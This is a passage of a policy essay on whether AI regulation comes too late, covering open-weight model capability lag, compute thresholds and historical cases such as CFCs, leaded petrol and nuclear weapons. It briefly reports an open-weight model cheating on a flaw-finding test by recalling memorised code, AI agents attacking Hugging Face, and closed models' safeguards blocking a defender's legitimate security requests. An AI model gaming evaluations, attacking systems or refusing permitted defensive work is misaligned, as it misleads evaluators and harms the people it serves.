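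The Frontier Act, a bill before Congress, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power could stop the successor but could not affect copies of the older model. The AI Kill Switch Act, also before Congress, would require developers to be able to shut down their advanced systems, and it has the same limit.

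If OpenAI publishes the successor's weights, the model moves from the right-hand column to the left within hours, so an exemption for open models would matter a great deal. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi argues that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model, whatever the government learns about the model. Legislators can exempt weaker open models without this problem, and Amodei says recent industry proposals for testing would do so.

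### Too early, then too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why governments so often miss the right moment. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee what harm it will do. He recalled that a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time the real harm is obvious, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". Writers now call this the *Collingridge dilemma*.

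Politicians have said for a decade that it is too early to regulate AI. In 2016 President Obama wanted little regulation while the technology was young, so that "a thousand flowers should bloom." In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, WLRN reports, and Representative Roger Williams said in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* that he would start by "letting the private sector see how they can compete". But Capstone had already concluded in 2024 that regulators "may already have lost too much ground."

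These are different people, and none of them is responsible for what the others said. But a country that believed each of them in turn would think it was too early to regulate, then too late, and never that it was time to act. This can happen even if everyone is sincere, because people who say "too early" usually want evidence of serious harm, while those who say "too late" need only show that some copies are out of reach.

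The industry letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If that means harm a model causes after publication, then proof of harm from an open-weight model would arrive only when nobody can withdraw the model. AI also changes quickly while regulators wait. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, which was longer than OpenAI had existed. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

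Legislators can still act in time, because new dangers usually appear in closed models before open ones. Anthropic, for example, announced what Mythos could do while the weights were still on its own machines. Legislators could treat a result like that as evidence about every later model of similar strength. Amodei's proposal follows this logic by requiring tests of both open and closed models at the last point when the developer can hold them back. Senator Mark Warner made the same point about timing, telling Reuters that "we can't wait to have an incident and then look back".

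Scholars have criticised the Collingridge dilemma for making the choice look starker than it is. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt argued in 2010 that people know more at the start than Collingridge allowed, because researchers and their funders have purposes that others can judge before any product exists. AI is a good example. The companies have announced that they intend to build superintelligence, and Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Although his figure is a guess, it concerns the harm that, according to the dilemma, nobody can foresee.

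*How the State Built This AI Moment*, a 2023 New Atlantis article by the researchers Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm, disputes the idea that governments always act too late. Doezema and Frahm call AI "a horse we've bred and raised". Governments had paid for AI research, offered tax breaks and written national strategies to speed up its use. The US National Science Foundation, for example, had just announced $140 million for seven new AI institutes. The first draft of the EU's AI Act left out general-purpose AI, partly because of lobbying by large technology companies. In both cases, lawmakers already knew about the technology. A government that can speed up AI at an early stage can also attach conditions to its funding.

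Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek added in 2019 that a technology can change the values people judge it by. They studied how people discussed privacy in response to Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera. Such changes can make the dilemma harder to resolve, because people who have grown used to a product may no longer see its effects as harmful.

Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma. He advised decision-makers to expect mistakes and to prefer choices they could easily reverse. Publishing weights is almost impossible to reverse, which is a reason to test a powerful model first. But his advice can also favour open models. A hospital that builds its work around one company's closed model may find it hard to switch, and the open letter recommends open weights partly to protect against that dependence.

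### When a rule makes things worse

Some rules restrict people who obey the law and leave dangerous people better off. Amodei himself makes this argument against a proposal to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He writes that the ban would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

Such a rule can do harm if it takes tools away from defenders. In the earlier example, reachable companies supply the models behind 60% of AI-assisted crime. If 95% of the criminals using those models switch to others, crime falls by only 3%. If security teams also lose access to the models and this raises total crime by 5%, the rule has made things worse. The open letter raises this concern about cybersecurity, where it says defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

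A badly designed rule may also push customers towards suppliers it doesn't cover. Dawn reports growing interest in open models, especially Chinese ones, after the American restrictions of June 2026. Its usage figures are weak evidence that the restrictions caused this. On OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June, so most of the fall probably came before the restrictions. Price also explains some of it. But a business that has lost access to a closed model overnight has good reason to keep an open one in reserve.

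The danger of helping attackers depends on the field. A security team can use a model to find a flaw and repair it in days, so taking the model away does harm. Amodei expects biology to be different, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. In that case, giving everyone the same model would help attackers more than defenders.

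Supporters of regulation therefore have to show whom a rule would bind and what those people would do next. Mint takes the argument seriously and rejects a permanent block on powerful models as unworkable, but still supports rules. It favours testing each model and releasing it to trusted institutions before the public, so that defenders can use it first. If a weak rule fails, that can be as much a reason to strengthen it as to drop it. A rule that reached more developers, for example through the supply of chips, would leave attackers with fewer other sources of models.

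## How fast do AI capabilities spread, and what stays within reach of rules?

The "too late" argument is right that nobody can recall a published model. The developer also permanently loses the power to monitor or ban users, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Whether people beyond the reach of rules already have a given capability depends on the *capability lag*, the time the capability takes to spread from the frontier to followers such as open-weight developers.

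### How a capability gets out

A capability spreads fastest when a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then copy the files within hours. But developers decide model by model whether to publish. Meta published its Llama models and then kept Muse Spark closed. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights while it finished its safety work. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the research firm RedMonk finds that developers now wait longer between announcing a model and publishing it, increasingly for commercial reasons.

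A follower can also train its own model, which gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. Or it can imitate a stronger model through *distillation*, which means training on that model's answers to many questions. In 2023 a Stanford team built a chatbot called Alpaca this way for less than $600, using 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that such copies picked up ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. Distillation works better when the follower's model is already strong.

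The US government has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. Several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at hacking. This is plausible because distillation can copy only what appears in the original model's answers, and closed models refuse many requests for help with attacks.

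Thieves and leakers can spread weights too. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted it online. Ideas also spread through people and papers. Anthropic's founders had helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that reasoned step by step, but kept the training method secret. DeepSeek matched it 130 days later, by the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). DeepSeek published both its model's weights and its training method.

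A law can stop a company from publishing its model weights or make it guard them better, but it can do much less about what a researcher remembers when she changes jobs.

### How many months behind

Researchers measure the lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model has caught up with and counting the time since that closed model came out. Epoch AI does this with its general index, and Raschka with a similar one from the firm Artificial Analysis. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses public and private tests in five fields. AISI measures hacking ability, as does a separate Epoch AI index that Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

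| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
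| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Epoch AI sets a low bar for open models to count as having caught up. It re-estimates every model's score many times from random samples of the test results, and an open model has caught up with a closed one if it does better in at least 5% of those estimates. If the open model's score had to be higher outright, the lag for early 2026 would be six months instead of four.

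AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on that test. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up.

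The British and American institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A model's average lag can therefore understate how dangerous it is. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and repeated failures on a real network might raise an alarm.

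The lag also changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka's figure had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

### Why the tests disagree

Estimates of how far a single open model lags behind closed ones can differ widely. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, level with GPT-4o. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a test built from unusual machine-learning problems, and finds that the same Llama model had only caught up with GPT-4, which was more than a year old.

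Public tests probably make the lag look too short, because developers can train their models to do well on them. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of those tests have never been public. *How far behind are open models* also finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

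A model's memory can also inflate its scores. The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so it may not change the measured gap between open and closed models much. More importantly, closed developers keep some of their best models private, so an index of public models misses them.

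Other problems make the lag look longer than it is. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them badly. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

On some tasks the gap nearly disappears. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic had announced Mythos only four months before GLM-5.3. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but a second test gave a similar result. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in November the firm A Security tested seven models on finding flaws planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found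 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The test did not include an Anthropic model.

Apart from such cases, the recent estimates of the lag range from about three to eight months. If they still held in early December 2026, anyone could download a model that does most of what public closed models could do in early April, but not what those models had become able to do since September.

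### What the same ability costs each year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard about every eight months, a fall of about 65% a year. The estimate's range is five to 14 months per halving, or a yearly fall of 81% to 45%. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of training further.

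Epoch AI's estimates for individual models suggest a similar pace. They count the arithmetic operations used in training, here in units of 10²⁴ (a 1 followed by 24 zeros):

| Model | Released | Training operations (10²⁴) | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 (very uncertain) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

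DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and outperformed it with less than a sixth of the training compute. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, a model released at that time would have needed almost exactly that fraction just to match GPT-4.

Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the largest improvements in method save far more compute on big training runs than on small ones, so progress for small models has been much slower than people assumed.

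The price of using a model has fallen faster, but estimates vary widely. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier and colleagues, 2025) compares the prices of the cheapest models that could reach a given test score at different times. Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. Morningstar's estimate of the fall since the end of 2024 is equivalent to a factor of only about six a year. Prices reflect competition as well as costs, since a company can sell at a loss to win customers.

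Users also need less hardware than before. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip catch up with the frontier within about a year. AISI calculates that a full-length attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

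### Why the leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the *access effect*), and every developer gets more performance for the same money (the *performance effect*). Because the richest developers also benefit, falling costs do not necessarily let others catch up.

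Suppose a leader spends $100 million on training a model and a follower has $10 million. If the cost of training the same model halves every eight months, the follower can afford it after about 27 months. By then the leader's $100 million buys ten times as much effective training as before. If the leader has also doubled its budget every year, it can afford about 46 times as much. The follower can now match the old model, but the gap in the effective training each can afford has grown from tenfold to about 46-fold.

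In practice, followers catch up much sooner than this. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with perhaps a ninth to a twelfth of the training compute. If the compute needed halves every eight months, it would fall by only about 40% in that time. Distillation, published methods and practice on public tests could explain the rest of the saving, as could errors in Epoch AI's rough estimate of GPT-5's training compute.

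Whether the leaders' advantage protects anyone depends on the task. An attacker needs a model good enough to beat a particular victim's defences, not the best one available. A stronger frontier model helps the victim only if the defenders can use it.

### What has not spread

The largest computing clusters belong to a few companies in a few countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the paper's dataset and China had 15%. Companies owned 80% of this computing power, up from 40% in 2019. The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, so the shares are approximate.

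Advanced chips remain scarce in China. Reuters reported that Z.ai postponed releases because it didn't have enough of them, after the US government tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies in other parts of Asia. Tom's Hardware expects this shortage, together with better defences against distillation, could widen the Chinese lag to nine months. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, which would make it less dependent on American ones.

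Anyone who downloads the strongest open weights still needs the hardware to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026). Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so just holding the model in memory would take ten of Nvidia's H200 chips. A criminal group could rent that many, but it could not easily run thousands of copies of the model at once, as a frontier developer can. At AISI's prices, ten full-length attacks with GLM-5.2 would cost $460, and 10,000 would cost $460,000. The larger sum would deter most gangs, but it would not deter a government.

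Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a model's weights become less valuable on their own as models do more of their computing while in use. A thief would then need a data centre as well as the weights.

Regulators can therefore still reach the companies that own the largest clusters, the cloud companies that rent them out, and the developers that hold the newest model weights. A new dangerous capability is also most likely to appear first at these companies.

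### Rules that count training

Some laws use the amount of computation in training to decide which models face extra rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶.

By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 is above the European training-compute threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it, although Kimi K2.5 is far more capable. Even GPT-5 would be below the Californian threshold. Training gets more efficient every year, so increasingly capable models stay below a fixed threshold.

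The way developers now improve models makes this worse. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and said that every gain came from *post-training*, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). GLM-5.2 had failed every time on a set of Anthropic's exploit tasks, while GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time. Both laws count post-training towards the total, but if a modest amount of it adds a dangerous skill, the total can stay below the threshold.

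Neither law counts the computing power a customer uses to run the model. In AISI's network attack, models generally got further as they processed more text. A model might therefore be harmless when run with little computing power but dangerous when run with a lot, and nobody could tell this from the size of its training run.

A lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous models, but also many harmless ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if other evidence shows that it is risky enough. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends training compute as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely. Unlike testing, this filter can be applied before a model exists, because developers can estimate the size of a training run before it starts.

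### Using the lag to prepare

One response to the spread of AI is to accept it and prepare. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should use this time to strengthen society's defences. Permanently stopping the spread would require increasingly intrusive controls, because the same capability needs less computing power each year.

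In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also favour resilience, with many defences placed outside the model. A marketer and a fraudster can give a model the same request for a persuasive email, but an email filter can check the sender and the links. They add that concentrating control of AI creates single points of failure.

Preparation works only if defenders learn about a capability early enough to act before attackers have it. Anthropic's selected partners had access to Mythos from April 2026, about four months before GLM-5.3 came close to it on one test. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. At that rate, four months is enough time for many repairs, but not for the slowest organisations, which are often the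 most vulnerable.

The buffer is much shorter for some attacks. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Software makers can respond only by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

Cryptographers may have more time to prepare. In late 2026 Anthropic's unreleased models found a new theoretical attack on mathematics that protects encrypted data. The attack has no practical use yet, and a group of outside cryptographers reviewed it and called for investment in more resilient systems, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*. This is the best case for early warning, but it depended on Anthropic choosing to share the discovery.

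Toner's approach also assumes that a defence exists and that people will pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, which would leave time to adapt. If they are wrong, or if a capability favours attackers as strongly as Amodei fears in biology, preparation alone could fail.

### Keeping dangerous models closed

The alternative is to keep the most dangerous capabilities out of open releases. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot.

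Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that open models protect people too. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, it tried to get help from closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, @IT reports. The company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Closed developers could solve part of this problem by giving trusted defenders fuller access, but someone would have to decide in advance whom to trust.

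Keeping dangerous models closed works only if tests can identify them before release, nobody steals them, and other developers don't soon publish equally capable ones. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because most of the strongest open models come from China, beyond the reach of American law. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for safety work, which suggests that Chinese companies may hold back for their own reasons, but it soon published the weights anyway. American policy also has a gap, because the White House's voluntary reviews of models for cyber risk reportedly leave out open ones.

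*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a paper from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes a compromise. Companies that wanted antitrust protection to cooperate on security would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, but only after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The paper concedes that the range of models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe to publish may be narrow.

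Even a rule that every country obeyed would only lengthen the adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. If training costs keep halving every eight months, a dangerous model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $1 million in four and a half years.

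## Has regulation worked on other technologies after they had spread?

Governments have often regulated a technology only after millions of people had come to rely on it. Some of these late rules greatly reduced the harm, and others failed.

| Technology | When it spread | Binding rules | What happened afterwards | What helped or hindered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | From the 1930s | Treaty of 1987 | Countries eliminated over 99% of the controlled substances | Few producers; workable substitutes |
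| Leaded petrol | From 1923 | US limits from the 1970s; last country stopped in 2021 | Average US blood lead fell 78% in about a decade | Few makers of the additive; other ways to improve fuel |
| US cars | From the 1910s | Law of 1966 | Deaths per mile fell 80% by 2019 | A few large carmakers |
| Nuclear weapons | Five countries by 1964 | Treaty of 1968 | Nine countries have them today | Scarce materials, but strong motives |
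| Strong encryption | 1990s | US export controls already in force; mostly dropped in 2000 | Over 800 foreign products by 1999 | Anyone could copy the code |
| Shared music files | From 1999 | Copyright law already in force | US music revenue fell by more than half by 2014 | Free copies; millions of users |
| Recombinant DNA | Few laboratories by 1974 | US funding rules of 1976, after a voluntary pause | No known outbreak | Few scientists; one main funder |

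The ozone treaty shows that a late rule can do a lot of good and still leave behind harm that an earlier one would have prevented.

### Thirteen years from warning to treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays for decades before anyone knew they were dangerous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

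The Montreal Protocol at first required only a 50% cut in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992, and every country eventually joined. They have now eliminated more than 99% of the controlled substances, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025). *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman and colleagues, 2009) simulated continued growth in these chemicals and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been destroyed by 2065.

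The delay still causes damage because some CFCs stay in the air for more than a century. SciTechDaily's *This Year's Antarctic Ozone Hole Was Shockingly Small* (2025) reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen only about a third of the way from their peak in 2000 to their level before the ozone hole. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 across most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica, 92 years after the chemists' warning. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that space debris and emissions from chemicals that factories still use as raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

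The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to whether the treaty works, because it also depends on the weather. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, but a NASA scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) said it could have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their peak.

CFCs were easier to control because a few companies made nearly all of the world's supply, and Du Pont alone made about a quarter. Du Pont had fought early restrictions, but it came to support international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop production. It expected to sell the replacements, which a ban would force customers to buy. Critics of AI regulation treat this kind of self-interest as a warning sign, but in this case it helped the public. The treaty also restricted trade with countries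 that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for new equipment.

Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, were rising although countries had reported almost no production. Researchers traced at least half of the unexpected emissions to eastern China, and NOAA reports that emissions then fell substantially. Because the monitoring network has gaps, nobody can be sure that all the unexpected emissions have stopped.

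### Leaded petrol and unsafe cars

American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines knocking. People already knew lead was a poison. Five workers died after exposure at a New Jersey refinery in 1924, and sales stopped the next year while a government committee studied the danger. The committee found no good grounds for a ban but wanted more research, and sales resumed in 1926. US regulators did not begin to phase lead out until the 1970s.

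In 1994, James Pirkle and colleagues reported that the average amount of lead in national blood samples had fallen from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 2.8 around 1990. They attributed most of the fall to the removal of lead from petrol and from the solder in food cans. Refiners could improve their fuel without lead for a few cents a gallon at most. Carmakers also needed unleaded petrol, because lead ruined the catalytic converters they began fitting in the mid-1970s to meet pollution rules.

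But lead had already harmed people during half a century of delay, and later rules could not undo that harm. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that lead from petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each.

The harm from cars was easy to see. About 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads by 1966, when Congress told the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles. That year 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles driven, compared with 1.1 in 2019. At the 1966 rate, about 179,000 people would have died on American roads in 2019, instead of about 36,000.

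The law accounts for only part of the difference. The death rate had already fallen by about three-quarters between the early 1920s and 1966, although it rose in the last few of those years. Roads and emergency medicine also improved after 1966. In 2015 Charles Kahane, of the federal road safety agency, estimated that vehicle technology such as seat belts, airbags and safer steering columns had saved about 614,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Carmakers had introduced some of these features before any rule required them.

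Requiring manufacturers to install seat belts did not get most American drivers to wear them. New cars had to have belts from 1968, but only about 14% of drivers wore them in 1983. States began to require drivers to wear them in 1984, and by 2019 about 91% did.

### Nine nuclear powers instead of 25

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Five countries had tested one by 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered, most of which ended without a bomb.

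The treaty is only part of the reason. Taiwan and South Korea ended their nuclear weapons programs under American pressure, and countries the United States had promised to defend had less need for weapons of their own. That promise was a substitute for the bomb, much as new refrigerants were for CFCs. Israel, India and Pakistan had no such protection, never signed the treaty, and built weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came too late to disarm the five countries that already had the bomb. It let them keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. The world's stockpile grew from nearly 40,000 warheads in 1968, when the treaty was signed, to about 70,000 in 1986, and has since fallen to about 12,000.

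A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, expensive plants. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, notes that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. Inspectors can still miss a plant. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but hid an enrichment programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. Countries can also leave the treaty, as North Korea did in 2003, three years before it tested a bomb.

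### Code that fitted in a book

US law treated strong encryption as a weapon. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export encryption software only if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days using idle time on his colleagues' computers.

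By then much stronger encryption was available abroad. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann had released a free program called PGP, which soon spread over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. His supporters also published the source code as a book, because the controls did not cover books, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into computers. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government dropped most of the controls in January 2000.

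Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* mentions the attempt to limit cryptography alongside the Asilomar conference on DNA, as if both showed how societies manage new risks. That is generous, because the government abandoned its controls on cryptography. The controls did have some effect, since many people used whatever weak encryption came with their software. But they also left a hazard. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick about a third of secure websites into using the old export-grade keys. The controls were a bad idea as well as too late to enforce, and few people now regret that they failed, because online shopping and banking depend on strong encryption.

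Record companies had a stronger legal position, because copying songs without permission was already illegal when Napster began helping people do it in 1999. The companies sued within six months, and Napster shut down in July 2001. Its users moved to services that had no central computer a court could order shut down. The industry then took legal action against about 35,000 people, but file-sharing continued.

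US revenue from recorded music fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to $6.7 billion in 2014. Economists disagree about how much file-sharing contributed to the fall, because people also began buying single songs instead of whole albums. Revenue recovered once subscription services gave listeners a cheap and convenient alternative, and it reached $17.7 billion in 2024, before adjusting for inflation. Copyright law had done little to stop people copying files at home, but it helped with the recovery because streaming companies have offices and bank accounts and must pay for licences.

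### Scientists who stopped early

In 1973 biologists found a practical way to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Some feared they might create a new disease by accident. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous, and as far as anyone knows they did. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work under strict precautions.

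In 1974 a committee asked scientists to voluntarily pause certain kinds of recombinant DNA experiments. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* overstates this pause by describing it as a ban on all recombinant DNA experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the precautions into rules for research it funded. It later relaxed many of these rules as scientists found little sign of danger.

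No known outbreak has come from this research. But the experiments turned out to be safer than many people had feared, so nobody can say whether the precautions prevented a disaster. Researchers also gave up little by pausing, since the pause lasted only about seven months.

AI companies face much more commercial pressure than the scientists at Asilomar did. Homeland Security Newswire argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but that "commercial rivals rarely hold back". There was already some commercial interest in recombinant DNA in 1974, when Stanford University applied for a patent on the technique during the pause. But Genentech, the first large company built on it, was founded in 1976, the year after the Asilomar conference.

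Competition tested the rules once companies and universities began racing to produce insulin from bacteria. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results. The next year a Harvard team had to take its human insulin experiments to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech and its partners won the race by building the gene from chemicals, which was less strictly regulated. The rules survived commercial competition despite a breach, while the voluntary pause was never tested in this way.

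### Factories, substitutes and free copies

CFCs, leaded petrol and cars each came from a few companies that needed large factories to make them. Scientists could measure the harm, customers had affordable alternatives, and nobody could copy the products for free.

Regulation has worked even when the harm was not obvious. Nobody can see the ozone layer, and most people with lead in their blood did not feel ill, but satellites and blood tests gave regulators figures that industry found hard to dispute. Visible harm does not guarantee a quick response. Traffic deaths had been obvious for half a century before Congress set national standards.

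Seven cases cannot show which feature matters most, because several usually occur together. Nuclear weapons are the closest to an exception. They have few producers and a severe physical bottleneck, but there is no good substitute for a country that feels threatened, and control has only partly succeeded. Music files remained free to copy, yet legal sales recovered when a good substitute arrived.

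Alcohol is a useful test case because it is a physical product that many people can make. When the United States banned it in 1920, consumption fell to about 30% of its previous level, according to estimates by the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel. It rose back to 60% or 70% within several years as illegal producers took over. The ban reduced drinking even though many people broke it, but it also made criminals rich, and the country repealed it in 1933.

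Developing AI and using AI are quite different on these five features:

| Feature | Developing frontier models | Using AI |
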